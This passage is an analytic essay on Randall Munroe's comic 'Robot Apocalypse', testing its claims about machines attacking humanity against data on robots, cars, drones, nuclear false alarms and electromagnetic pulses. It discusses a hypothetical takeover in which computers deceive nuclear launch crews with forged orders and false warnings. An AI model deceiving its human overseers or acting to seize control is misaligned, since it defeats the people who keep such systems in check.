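# Randall Munroe's "Robot Apocalypse": could today's machines overthrow humanity?

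## The article, its question and its starting assumption

Randall Munroe's *Robot Apocalypse* is a short comic essay about whether machines could wipe out humanity. Munroe, an American cartoonist who draws the webcomic xkcd, published it in the summer of 2012 as part of *What If?*, an online series in which he answers readers' hypothetical questions with physics, rough arithmetic and stick figures. A reader named Rob Lombino asked: "What if there was a robot apocalypse? How long would humanity last?" Munroe imagined every existing machine attacking people at once. He went through the machines kind by kind and found most of them nearly harmless, the main exception being nuclear weapons.

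In the article, "robot" means more or less any machine with a computer in it, including phones and family cars as well as laboratory robots and military drones. Much of the piece is jokes, but it also makes a real argument. Munroe assumes early on that no technology improves and that existing machines are simply reprogrammed to attack people blindly. The argument relies heavily on this current-machines assumption, which determines much of the answer before he considers any particular machine.

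### Munroe and the What If? series

On his website, Munroe gives his background as a physics degree from Christopher Newport University and a job working on robots at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. He started xkcd toward the end of his time there and left in 2006. The NASA work was less grand than it sounds. As he told an audience at New York Comic Con, in an account by AIPT (2019), a pop-culture site, he worked on robot navigation and built demonstrations for sensors that might one day go on planetary rovers. His machine explored the floor around the lab, avoiding obstacles. He discovered that it was strong enough to pull him, and rode it past puzzled colleagues on what he called the building's first circumnavigation "by an autonomous chariot system". (The story sits a little awkwardly beside his later claim that robots never work.)

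What If? grew out of teaching. In a conversation with The Atlantic that Neatorama's *Interview with Randall Munroe* (2012) reproduces, Munroe recalled volunteering to teach high school students about energy at a weekend program at MIT. The lecture felt dry until he brought up Yoda, the *Star Wars* character who lifts things with his mind. The students then began throwing out questions about other films, and he spent the second half of the class solving them. He still picked questions that way two years into the series. "Do I want to know the answer to this?" was his basic test, as he put it in Solliday's *XKCD creator answers 'What if?'*

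*what if? (blog)*, a page on the fan wiki explain xkcd, fairly describes Munroe's method as taking a question extremely literally and answering it seriously, however silly it is. In the blog's first article, a pitcher throws a baseball at 90% of the speed of light, causing something like a nuclear explosion that flattens everything within about a mile. Munroe then consults the rules of baseball and suggests a ruling of "hit by pitch".

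He usually makes order-of-magnitude estimates, rough calculations meant to be right to within about a factor of ten. The third article puts Yoda's power output at 19.2 kilowatts, worth about $2 an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Such estimates are only as good as their inputs. The eleventh article estimates how long a person would have to lie outdoors, mouth open, before a bird's dropping landed in it. If the world's birds were spread evenly over the Earth's surface and each produced one dropping an hour, the average wait would be about 195 years. Under a power line where birds gather, the wait is more like a few hours, according to the wiki's summary. Changing only the assumption about where the birds are makes the wait hundreds of thousands of times shorter.

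"Robot Apocalypse" was the fifth article in the series, which began on July 10, 2012, and published new pieces on Tuesdays. Explain xkcd dates the article to Tuesday, July 31. This is consistent with an August 1 post on the blog Boing Boing, which recommended it as that week's installment.

### The argument in order

Munroe opens by saying he is "by no means an expert", then lists his experience with robots. Besides his NASA job, he did an undergraduate project on robotic navigation, took part in school robotics competitions and worked on homemade underwater vehicles when he was young, and has watched many hours of robot fights on television. Based on this experience, he first claims that a robot revolution would end quickly, with the robots breaking down or getting stuck against walls, because robots "never, ever work right".

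That is thin evidence, and he plainly exaggerates for effect. The next passage has more substance. In the *Terminator* films, machines hunt down the last humans, and one familiar image shows metal androids striding over a mountain of human skulls. Munroe asks the reader to think about the footing. Most people could not keep their balance on a heap of skulls, even after a lifetime of practice at walking. The joke is also a correct observation about robotics, where staying upright on loose ground is a hard problem.

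He then grants that technology keeps improving, adds that "we have a long way to go", and sets the futuristic version of the question aside. He instead assumes an uprising of today's machines and describes "a few snapshots" of it.

The snapshots begin in the laboratory, where experimental robots charge the door and fall over. Munroe then moves to phones, cars, factory robots, battlebots (machines that hobbyists build to fight each other in arenas), military bomb-disposal and riot-control robots, and finally armed drones. The article's only worked calculation estimates how many cars are on American roads at any moment. Cars and drones are the only machines in this part of the survey that he treats as a serious danger, and he expects even their damage to fall well short of decisive.

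Then he turns to the nuclear arsenal, "the big one", and the tone shifts. People have to turn the launch keys, but they act on orders and information that come through computers, and in this scenario the computers can falsify both. Some crews would ignore a false order, Munroe writes, and "some certainly wouldn't". He then argues that if the machines want to take over from people, and not just kill them, they need to survive. A nuclear explosion gives off an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics, so a few explosions high in the atmosphere might destroy the machines.

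Munroe ends the article by asking whether the computers have ever played tic-tac-toe. He is alluding to *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a military computer plays the game against itself until it finds that neither side can win, and then draws the same conclusion about nuclear war. He had alluded to the film before, in a comic mapping the moves of tic-tac-toe. Its caption, "The only winning move is to play, perfectly", reverses the film's most famous line. *Randall Munroe* (2012), an interview in Math Horizons, begins with that comic.

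Lombino asked how long humanity would last, but Munroe never gives a length of time. The closest he comes is "Hours later", when most of the laboratory robots are in nearby bathrooms attacking the paper towel dispensers. He predicts that the revolution would end "quickly", but that describes the robots' failure, not humanity's survival time. He leaves open whether people would muddle through or a nuclear attack would have "doomed our civilization", with its electromagnetic pulse also disabling most of the machines. Summaries tend to be more definite. Explain xkcd says that humanity "would most likely survive" and that using nuclear weapons would hurt the machines more than people. Munroe wrote only that the weapons *could* be more dangerous to the robots, and he gave no odds on survival.

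### What the assumption fixes and what it grants

Munroe's answer is slightly evasive for a series famous for taking questions literally. Most people use "robot apocalypse" to mean a future event with better robots, but Munroe openly substitutes an uprising of the machines that already exist. This makes the question answerable, because nobody can estimate the top speed of a robot that hasn't been built, whereas the drones, cars and factory arms of 2012 had known weights, ranges and fuel tanks.

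The rule holds the hardware constant, so a robot that could not turn a doorknob before the revolt still cannot. It also more or less implies that the number of machines stays constant, which matters for rare ones such as bomb-disposal robots and means that the attackers cannot build reinforcements. Munroe addresses that possibility only in a joke about factory robots, half of which attack humanity by assembling things and half by refusing to. Skill stays constant too, since the machines acquire a new goal but no new abilities. The word "blindly" matters here because a car with the goal of running someone over still has no means of finding anyone.

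In exchange, Munroe gives the machines an advantage that no real attacker has ever had. Every computer on Earth is turned against humanity at the same moment, without warning and without anyone having to break into it. He does not explain who reprograms them or why, and his argument does not depend on it. In this one respect, the scenario is far worse than anything a security planner would normally consider, so when he finds that a class of machine could do little harm, the finding is fairly strong *for that class of machine as it stood in 2012*. For example, if all the battlebots in the world attacking together are no great threat, a few of them certainly are not.

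Munroe's argument is most open to criticism where it restricts the machines' skill. By ruling out planning along with new hardware, he assumes away much of what makes fictional robots frightening, and he then breaks his own rule. A computer that sends a launch crew an order convincing enough to obey is not just attacking blindly. A few lines later he also changes the machines' goal from destroying people to replacing them, because his hopeful ending requires attackers with a reason to preserve themselves. The machines in the last paragraphs are therefore rather different from the ones that fell over in the laboratory doorway.

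The claim that robots never work right is also less important to the argument than its placement suggests. It applies to the laboratory robots but not to phones or cars, which worked very well in 2012, and Munroe does not claim otherwise. He argues instead that phones and cars are limited by what they can physically reach.

"Our current machines" means whatever machines exist when somebody says it. Anyone who applies Munroe's rule in a later year therefore has to repeat the survey with that year's cars, drones and walking robots, and his reasoning doesn't guarantee the same result.

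### Reception and publishing history

The article received friendly coverage. Boing Boing's August 1 post called Munroe "rather sanguine" about the uprising, given "the general uselessness of robots in the field", and quoted the jokes about the door thresholds, the paper towel dispenser, and the battlebots that a person can escape by sitting on the kitchen counter and destroy by letting the sink overflow. Gizmodo's *This is how a real robot uprising would play out*, a post for the science-fiction site io9, judged such an uprising "pretty innocuous", closer to *The Brave Little Toaster*, a children's film about household appliances, than to a *Terminator* sequel. It quoted the mountain of skulls and, to its credit, the current-machines assumption in full. It also made more of Munroe's expertise than he did himself, presenting his "pretty serious background in robotics" as what qualified him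 to answer.

A shorter post, Gizmodo's *How to Survive a Robot Apocalypse*, reduced the lesson to "just add water" and quoted only the passages about the battlebots and the sink. It introduced the subject with robots that become sentient and rebel, which is not Munroe's scenario.

None of these three posts mentions nuclear weapons, so readers who didn't click through got the slapstick but missed the one part of the survey in which Munroe thought civilization might fall. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* (2012) does include that passage. At The Dish, Patrick Appel's *Bugs In The Robot Revolution* (2012) pairs the paper-towel joke with a reader's objection.

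Publishers have twice used the article to advertise books that do not seem to contain it. In March 2014, Munroe announced the first What If? book on the xkcd blog (2014), promising new answers and revised versions of "some of my favorite articles from the site". A fan of the series picked out robot uprisings among other columns in Boing Boing's *Randall "XKCD" Munroe is doing a What If? book!* (2014), and the publisher's description of the book included Lombino's question, but the book has no such chapter. The contents list of Munroe's *What if?* (2014) in East Carolina University's library catalog, which runs from "Global windstorm" to "Richter 15", does not mention robots. In explain xkcd's *What If? chapters*, a table that matches each online article to its place in print, the entries for "Robot Apocalypse" are blank for both the 2014 book and its 2022 sequel.

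The tenth-anniversary edition of 2024 repeats the pattern. The publicity on xkcd's *what if?* page mentions the robot question again, but explain xkcd's editors describe the edition as a revision of the old book with one bonus chapter. An editor who had a copy reported in explain xkcd's *Talk:what if? articles* that the new chapter is about blasting the Moon with ever more powerful lasers. Such publicity is weak evidence of what the book contains. Hachette UK's *What If? 10th Anniversary Edition* (2024) omits the robots and advertises a *Tyrannosaurus rex* loose in New York, which is also missing from the 2014 contents list because that article went into the 2022 sequel. The wiki's index also lists no video of "Robot Apocalypse" from Munroe's YouTube channel, so the website appears to be the only place where he has published it.

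## Why most machines would do little harm

In Munroe's survey, nearly every machine has some physical handicap that keeps it from hurting many people. Phones cannot move, factory arms are fixed in place, and laboratory robots would probably fall over while trying to leave the lab. He was describing the machines of 2012, so this section considers whether he was right about each handicap then and whether it still applies. Some handicaps are as limiting as ever, but drones have largely overcome their most important one.

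### Phones, factory arms and fighting robots

Munroe imagines phones attacking with piercing noises and credit card bills, then vibrating their way across kitchen tables in the hope of dropping onto somebody's toes. The joke is accurate about the mechanics. A phone can barely move itself except by buzzing, and fourteen years of new models have not added legs. For direct physical attack, this limit still holds completely. (What a hostile phone could do with its network connection is a different problem, which Munroe waves away with a crack about the financial system.)

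Factory robots are the biggest machines most people would call robots, and they are dangerous to anyone within their reach. But they are bolted to the floor, so the danger ends once the workers step back. After that, as Munroe points out, all they can do is assemble things. Factory arms are still bolted down, but many warehouses now use wheeled robots, which need flat floors and would struggle on stairs.

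Munroe says people could escape battlebots by sitting on the kitchen counter and destroy them by letting the sink overflow. Flooding is the weaker defense, because a builder can waterproof a robot's electronics, but a wheeled machine still couldn't climb onto the counter. Munroe doesn't mention that most battlebots have no sensors for finding people, because a human driver normally steers them by radio, and this may be the best reason not to worry. If reprogramming adds no new abilities, they could only charge around at random.

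### Balance and doors

According to the article, laboratory robots fall over, cannot work a doorknob, and mistake a paper towel dispenser for a person. The best public test of these claims came three years later, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in California. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks that a disaster site might require, including driving a car, using a power tool, climbing stairs and going through a door.

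According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015), 23 teams competed and three earned full marks. The winner, KAIST of South Korea, finished in 44 minutes. More robots failed at the door than at any other task. Some stood facing it for most of the round, some fell while trying to open it, and others opened it but fell going through. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had been building humanoids since the 1990s, said at the two-day event that anyone worried about the robot apocalypse "just needs to keep their doors closed", which is more or less Munroe's joke.

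Munroe exaggerated when he wrote that robots "never, ever work right", but less than it might seem. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected teams' own explanations of their problems in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up on its own. On the first day, people had to use a gantry to hoist the fallen machines upright, as IEEE Spectrum's *DRC Finals* describes. The exception was CHIMP, a robot on tracks, which righted itself. One robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by four centimeters. Another team had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practiced with. Atkeson's own team did not fall in the finals, but its robot typically ran for hours or, at most, days before some component failed.

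If anything, the contest made the robots look more capable than they were, because human operators picked out objects for them and corrected their footsteps, and most teams knew in advance what kind of door handle to expect. Operators on all of the top six teams also made major errors. Atkeson and colleagues conclude that the operators were responsible for both the robots' good performance and many of their failures. The robots in Munroe's scenario have no friendly operators, so they would avoid those errors but also lose most of their competence.

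The door problem began to look less permanent in February 2018, when the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video of two four-legged robots getting through a closed door. One robot used an arm on its back to pull the door open and hold it for the other. The video drew more than four million views in a day, and many viewers joked that humanity was doomed. *1955*, a page on the fan wiki explain xkcd about a comic Munroe drew in response, says the video seems to undercut his earlier reassurance. A commenter there adds that the door had a lever handle, which is easier to open than a knob. The video also shows only a success, so viewers can't tell from it how often the robots failed.

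Xue, He and colleagues (2025) later reported success rates in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*. They trained a humanoid robot entirely in simulation, on thousands of variations in lighting, materials and door mechanics, and then tested it on real doors it had never seen. The robot used an ordinary color camera and sensors in its joints. On its own, it got through 83% of the time, compared with 80% when experts controlled it through a virtual-reality headset and 60% when beginners did. It was also faster on its own than with either group in control.

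That is a large improvement on 2015, when no robot was fully autonomous, but it is still well short of human performance. The human operators in the comparison had to control the robot's body and could not feel the handle, so matching them is much easier than matching a person who opens the door by hand. The robot started one meter from the door, roughly facing it, and the handles were levers and push bars. At 83% per door, a robot with one attempt at each would have about a 57% chance of getting through three in a row (0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83), assuming the attempts are independent.

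A robot loose in a building would also do better if it didn't depend on a computer elsewhere. Calvert (2026), in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, lists independence from external systems as a desirable characteristic of the software that directs a humanoid's actions. The humanoid in *ViLoMan* (2026) walked up to a door and closed it using only its onboard computer, and its successful runs took an average of 6.6 seconds. However, closing doors would do little to help robots overthrow humanity.

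Robots' balance has improved faster than their ability to open doors. Xue and colleagues write that "humanoid kung fu and backflips are solved" before robots can open doors by color vision alone. In April 2025 a humanoid ran a half marathon in Beijing in about two hours and forty minutes, with people alongside to change its batteries, and in August 2026 Robohub published highlights of the first eleven-a-side humanoid soccer match. The paper towel dispenser is the most outdated part of Munroe's scenario. Telling a person from a bathroom fixture was hard for a robot in 2012, but it is now routine for software that runs on a phone.

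Brooks's doubts about humanoids only partly support Munroe. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he argues that companies are trying to teach robots to use their hands mainly from video, which leaves out touch and force. He thinks it "pure fantasy" that humanoids will match people at manual work within decades. He has a stake in the matter because his own company sells wheeled warehouse robots. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has a much larger stake on the other side. He told journalists in March 2025 that the problem was only "a few-years-away", according to Scientific American. The dispute over dexterity matters less to whether robots could do harm than it does to investors, because a robot that cannot button a shirt could still knock somebody down.

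Brooks also advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-sized walking robot, because a humanoid that loses its balance pumps a great deal of energy into its legs, which can hit a bystander hard. Doubling a robot's size in every dimension multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks reckons that the energy rises by the same factor. The energy of the fall itself rises closer to sixteenfold, because the heavier body also has twice as far to drop. In Munroe's version, the danger is past once the robots fall over, but a large humanoid's fall is itself dangerous to anyone standing next to it.

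Balance, doors and perception all limit robots less than they used to, and perception hardly limits them now. Humanoid robots pose little danger today mostly because there are so few of them. Manufacturers shipped somewhat more than ten thousand in 2025, or between one and two for every million people on Earth.

### Counting the cars

Cars could be more dangerous because there are so many of them. Munroe first dismisses parked cars, which would mostly hit trees and telephone poles because they have no way of sensing where they are going. He then asks how many people are driving at any given time, since they are already inside the cars.

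Munroe estimates how many American cars are moving at any moment from the distance they travel. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and he assumes a moving car averages 30 miles an hour, which gives 100 billion hours of driving a year. Dividing that by the roughly 8,766 hours in a year gives an average of about 11.4 million cars moving at once, which Munroe rounds to ten million.

Both of his inputs are reasonable. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026) gives 2.970 trillion miles for the twelve months to June 2012, just before the article appeared, and 3.337 trillion for the twelve months to June 2026. The speed looks like a guess, but the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025) supports it. Drivers in 2024 reported covering 31.1 miles a day in 60.4 minutes, or 30.9 miles an hour. The survey also estimates total driving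 time directly, at 96 billion hours a year, which provides a second answer without using Munroe's speed.

| Figures used | Miles a year | Hours of driving a year | Vehicles moving at an average moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munroe's round numbers | 3 trillion | 100 billion | 11.4 million |
| Year to June 2012 | 2.970 trillion | 99 billion | 11.3 million |
| Year to June 2026 | 3.337 trillion | 111 billion | 12.7 million |
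| Drivers' survey, 2024 | 2.95 trillion | 96 billion | 11.0 million |

The official mileage includes trucks and buses as well as cars, which may explain part of the gap between the last two rows. The agreement is excellent for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Traffic varies widely around that average over the day. On urban interstate highways, the hour starting at 4 p.m. carries 7.2% of weekday traffic, while the hours starting at 1 a.m. and 2 a.m. carry 0.6% each, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation’s Highways 2026* (2026). An even spread would put about 4.2% in every hour. If traffic nationwide followed the urban interstate pattern, roughly 22 million vehicles would be moving at the afternoon peak and fewer than 2 million in the early morning. The real national swing is probably a bit smaller, because time zones reach rush hour at different times. Still, a revolt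 that began at 2 a.m. would catch far fewer people on the road than one that began at the afternoon peak.

The same figures support Munroe's conclusion that cars would take "a heavy toll, but not a decisive one". The Federal Highway Administration reports 5.2 trillion person-miles of road travel in 2024 and 3.3 trillion vehicle-miles, or about 1.6 people per vehicle. The 12.7 million vehicles moving at a given time would therefore hold about 20 million people, or 6% of the US population. At the afternoon peak, the share would be closer to 10%. Even if all of them died, which is unrealistic, at least nine in ten Americans would not be in a moving vehicle. This estimate leaves out pedestrians, but the margin is large enough for Munroe's conclusion to hold.

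### Brakes, steering and driverless cars

Munroe assumes the cars can control the throttle, switch off the power steering and set off the air bags. He doesn't mention the brake pedal, but he notes that the driver can still pull the parking brake and steer, because the steering wheel is mechanically connected to the road wheels.

This was a real omission, and evidence was available at the time. Koscher, Czeskis and Roesner (2010) and their colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego tested a modern car in the laboratory and on the road. Once they had access to its computers, they could disable the brakes, apply the brake on a single wheel and stop the engine, all "independent of the driver's actions", as Scientific American put it. In 2011 the same researchers found that an attacker did not need physical access to the car. The second result was alarming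 for carmakers but matters little to Munroe's scenario, in which the cars are hostile from the start.

The first result matters because a driver in the scenario could not count on the brake pedal. The steering wheel would also offer less control than Munroe suggests, since a car that brakes on one side pulls toward that side. His ten million drivers would therefore be in more danger than he allowed, but the number of people at risk stays the same, so the mistake does not change his conclusion.

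Since then, drivers have lost some of the defenses he described. Many newer cars have an electric switch instead of a parking-brake lever. Tesla's Cybertruck, on sale since late 2023, has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Such cars are still rare, so most drivers still have a mechanical link to the wheels.

The bigger change is in what a car can sense. In 2012, almost no car could find a person to run over. Driverless taxis now detect pedestrians all day in order to avoid them. Under the current-machines assumption, reprogramming would reverse that aim and leave the detection intact, so these cars no longer have the 2012 limit. However, there are few of them. Waymo, the largest American operator, had between two and three thousand in late 2025. Driverless cars were also not entirely unsupervised. Brooks recalled that at the start of 2018, a self-driving car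 meant one that needed no human control once it had a destination. By 2025, the term meant a car with an empty driver's seat, while people watched remotely and occasionally intervened.

Ordinary cars have changed less dramatically but in far greater numbers. Many new ones use cameras or radar to detect pedestrians and brake automatically. Older cars stay on the road for a long time, however. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that about one trip in six in 2024 was in a vehicle more than 14 years old, built before Munroe wrote. His description of parked cars that "accelerate blindly" therefore still fits a shrinking share of today's traffic.

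### Military robots and drones

Munroe dismisses bomb-disposal and riot-control robots because there are "only so many of them" and most sit in storage. He jokes that a couple of firefighters could subdue any armed prototype that got loose. His point about numbers was right at the time, but it is weaker now because the war in Ukraine has brought ground robots into use by the thousand. They mainly carry supplies and wounded soldiers, though some carry guns.

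Munroe takes aerial drones more seriously, calling them the closest thing in existence to the Terminator. But he argues that they would soon run out of fuel and missiles, and that much of the fleet would be stuck behind hangar doors. He was right about the US fleet in 2012. The American military had about 7,500 drones at the start of that year, but most were Ravens, small unarmed scouts that a soldier launches by hand. The large armed types, the Predator and the Reaper, numbered a few hundred at most. If 300 of them had taken off with four missiles each, which is a generous assumption, they could have fired 1,200 missiles in total before needing people to reload them.

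In 2024 Ukraine alone made more than a million drones, well over a hundred times the American fleet of 2012. Most are small and cheap, and attack by flying an explosive charge into the target. Munroe's limit on missiles does not apply to them in the same way, because each drone is itself a missile and factories make replacements. His limit on fuel is tighter for each machine, because a small drone's battery lasts minutes, while a Predator could stay up for most of a day.

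Small drones are also fragile. For his 2019 book *How To*, Munroe asked the tennis champion Serena Williams to knock one out of the air with her serve, and she did it in three tries, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*. Few people serve as well as Williams, so this would not be a practical defense for most.

If a million drones each killed one person, about one in 8,000 people worldwide would die. That would be a catastrophe far worse than anything Munroe expected from drones, but humanity would easily survive it. Getting all of them into the air would also be difficult. Small drones come in packing crates rather than sitting in the hangars Munroe described, and somebody has to open each crate, fit the battery and attach the charge. Most small attack drones still rely on a human pilot watching through a camera, although a growing number can follow a target by themselves over the last stretch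 of the flight. Of all the machines in the survey, drones have changed most since Munroe described them, but their need for people on the ground has changed least among their limits.

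## Nuclear weapons and the electromagnetic pulse

Nuclear weapons, like attack drones, need people's help. Munroe argues that the machines could trick people into giving it, because the computers that deliver orders to launch crews "can lie". The world had about 12,000 nuclear warheads in 2025, so the machines would not need to fool everyone.

Munroe doesn't distinguish between a forged order to a missile crew and a false warning of an enemy attack. American crews check a launch order against a code on a sealed card that they keep in a locked safe, so the machines would need the code as well as a convincing message. A false warning needs no stolen code, because a president who believed it could give a genuine order to retaliate. False warnings have also happened by accident more than once.

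### False alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The warning came from a test scenario that had got into the live display. The operators could not immediately tell that it was false and began the procedure for responding to a mass attack. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard.

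Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo, forwards Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of why the false alarm went no further. Within about a minute, officers noticed that the warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. They judged the warning false in under six minutes.

Software for testing the computers had somehow fed its simulated attack into the regular display, and NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls a distortion. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told President Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had better information, but he also had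 an interest in defending the system.

In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip apparently replaced some of the zeros with 2s in routine messages about the number of missiles launched. Bomber crews started their engines before officers confirmed that the sensors showed no missiles. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, once got a call at 3 a.m. reporting 2,200 missiles, and was a minute from telephoning the president when another call canceled the alarm. The National Security Archive dates this call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to June 1980. June seems more likely, because the November alarm came during the working day.

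The best-known Soviet false alarm came on September 26, 1983, when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass such warnings up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. He reported a false alarm instead, because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles and he did not fully trust the satellites. Ground radar also showed nothing. The system had detected sunlight glinting off the tops of clouds, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*.

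Brown told Carter that the system "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". People could indeed override one computer, but largely because other instruments contradicted it. In Munroe's scenario, the satellites, radars and telephone exchanges would all give the same false information. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more than five missiles would not help much either, since hostile machines could show a thousand.

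Munroe doesn't mention that officers would have good reason to doubt their screens, because every other computer on Earth would be attacking at the same time. The false alarms support Munroe's claim that computers can mislead the people who control nuclear weapons, at least for several minutes. They don't show how many crews would obey a forged order, because none of the crews received one.

### Human control of launch decisions

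Munroe was right that no "Skynet-style system" gives the orders. The closest thing to one was Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that could make a nuclear strike semi-automatic if, for example, nuclear bombs were exploding and no one could reach the leadership. Even then, a few officers in a bunker had to launch the rockets that would transmit orders to the missile silos.

The US Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defense law passed the next month made it national policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including checks that a command is authentic. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution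 on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

These commitments mostly address the danger that a machine might make the decision itself. In Munroe's scenario, a human is already in the loop but is looking at a false screen. The part of the 2024 law about authentic commands comes closest to his concern, but a false warning could still lead to an authentic command.

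### How the pulse works

Munroe's hopeful ending depends on how many machines an electromagnetic pulse could reach. He says the pulse usually has a short range, but that a burst in the upper atmosphere would be much more powerful.

The physics supports Munroe's claim about the pulse's range. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) describes how the pulse arises. A bomb typically releases about 0.1% of its energy as gamma rays, a very energetic form of light. When it explodes in space, the rays travel freely until they meet thicker air, mostly between 20 and 40 kilometers up, and knock electrons off the molecules there. The Earth's magnetic field makes these electrons turn together. Moving charge is an electric current, so a vast layer of the atmosphere briefly acts like a radio antenna and sends a pulse toward the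 ground. The pulse often peaks within a few billionths of a second.

Near the ground, dense air absorbs the gamma rays before they get far, so the strongest fields occur only where the blast probably destroys the electronics anyway.

A high burst can affect everything within its line of sight. For a burst at height *h* above an Earth of radius *R*, the angle *θ* at the Earth's center between the point directly below the burst and the horizon satisfies cos *θ* = *R*/(*R* + *h*). At a height of 400 kilometers, cos *θ* is 6,371/6,771, or 0.941, so *θ* is 0.345 radians. The distance to the horizon along the ground is *Rθ*, or about 2,200 kilometers.

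That circle covers about 15 million square kilometers, nearly twice the area of the contiguous United States but only 3% of the Earth's surface. Reaching every machine on Earth would take at least 34 such bursts, and more in practice because the circles would have to overlap. Munroe's "few lucky strikes" could reach much of North America, Europe and East Asia, but they would miss many machines elsewhere.

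Much of the area in range would also get a fairly weak pulse. In one example from Savage and colleagues, a burst at 75 kilometers produced an average peak field across the exposed region of about a tenth of the maximum. A bigger bomb would not necessarily strengthen the pulse, because the maximum field depends very little on total explosive power.

People would also have trouble using the pulse as a weapon, because they would have to get a bomb into space and, in this scenario, the missile's guidance computer is one of the rebelling machines. Munroe's alternative, in which the machines cause the pulse through a blunder, is probably more plausible.

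### Starfish Prime and the Soviet tests

The best-known test of the effect was Starfish Prime, a 1.4-megaton American nuclear explosion 400 kilometers above the Pacific in July 1962. It set off burglar alarms and air-raid sirens 1,445 kilometers away in Honolulu, disabled a microwave telephone link, and put out some of the streetlights.

In *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, Vittitoe (1989) investigated the failure of about 30 strings of lights, or roughly 1% of the city's streetlights. Even severe storms typically knocked out only about four strings. The bulbs survived, but small protective disks in the transformer circuits failed, which repair crews could file clean and put back. Vittitoe concluded that the pulse was responsible but only just strong enough, which would explain why most strings kept working.

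Only one percent of the streetlights failed, but Hawaii was an easy test. It was close to the edge of the exposed region, its power lines were short, and the electronics of 1962 relied on tubes and heavy mechanical relays. The Soviet Union also held high-altitude tests that year, over land. According to Savage and colleagues, they damaged power-line insulators and diesel generators, and a buried communication line failed more than 600 kilometers from the point below the explosion. Modern electronics are generally more delicate, so a similar burst today would probably do more damage, though this has never been tested over a modern country.

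### What would happen to the machines

The EMP Commission, which the US Congress created to assess the threat, came closest to testing Munroe's claim on individual machines. It exposed 37 cars, built between 1986 and 2002, to simulated pulses of up to about 50,000 volts per meter.

| Result | Cars |
|---|---|
| Engine stopped, but the driver could restart it | 3 |
| Dashboard electronics needed repair | 1 |
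| Minor malfunction, such as blinking lights | 25 |
| No effect | 8 |

None of the cars was affected while switched off. Of 18 trucks, three stalled while running, and one of those had to go to a garage. The engineers stopped testing each vehicle at its first malfunction, so the cars with blinking lights might have done worse in a stronger field. The results also reveal little about cars built since, which contain far more electronics. Still, the cars' engines stopped only at about 30,000 volts per meter or above. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, estimates 50,000 volts per meter at the worst location on the ground (EPRI 2019). The field in most places within range would therefore probably be too weak to stop cars like these.

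Small machines are even harder to damage, because long wires collect most of the pulse's energy. Savage and colleagues dismiss the idea that a pulse would disable a wristwatch. An unplugged phone would probably survive for much the same reason. Munroe's claim that a few bursts could wipe out the machines "almost completely" therefore looks wrong as a description of direct damage.

The electricity grid is more vulnerable. Its long cables pick up the fast pulse and carry voltage surges into control equipment, including the relays that protect generators and transformers. Thotakura, Wu and colleagues, in *Impact Analysis of High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Coupling Effects*, warn that disturbing these relays creates a high risk of interrupting power generation. A slower part of the pulse is far weaker, at tens of volts per kilometer, but the voltage adds up along a line. At 20 volts per kilometer,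 a 300-kilometer line would pick up 6,000 volts, and the resulting current can overheat transformers.

EPRI's three-year study of the American transmission system, published in April 2019, found that a pulse could damage electronics and black out a region. It did not support predictions of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. Many of those predictions assumed that the slow pulse would destroy large transformers, which are hard to replace. Transformer Technology's *EPRI report reveals existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses* (2019) reported that EPRI found this damage would be "minimal".

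Some defense specialists thought this was too optimistic. *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (OTH Journal, 2019) presented a rebuttal that grew out of a meeting of nearly 200 military, government, academic and industry experts. EPRI's researchers also warned against reading too much into the result, since they had studied only transmission and a pulse "would hit everything". EPRI's later preliminary work found that the fast pulse could also cause widespread damage or disruption to local distribution. Jeffrey Carlson, who led a federally funded project on the problem at Sandia National Laboratories, told Sandia Lab News (2024) that even a short pulse could take out "a good portion" of the country's electric infrastructure. A long regional blackout is therefore a reasonable fear, but permanent loss of the whole grid is much less certain.

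### Life without electricity

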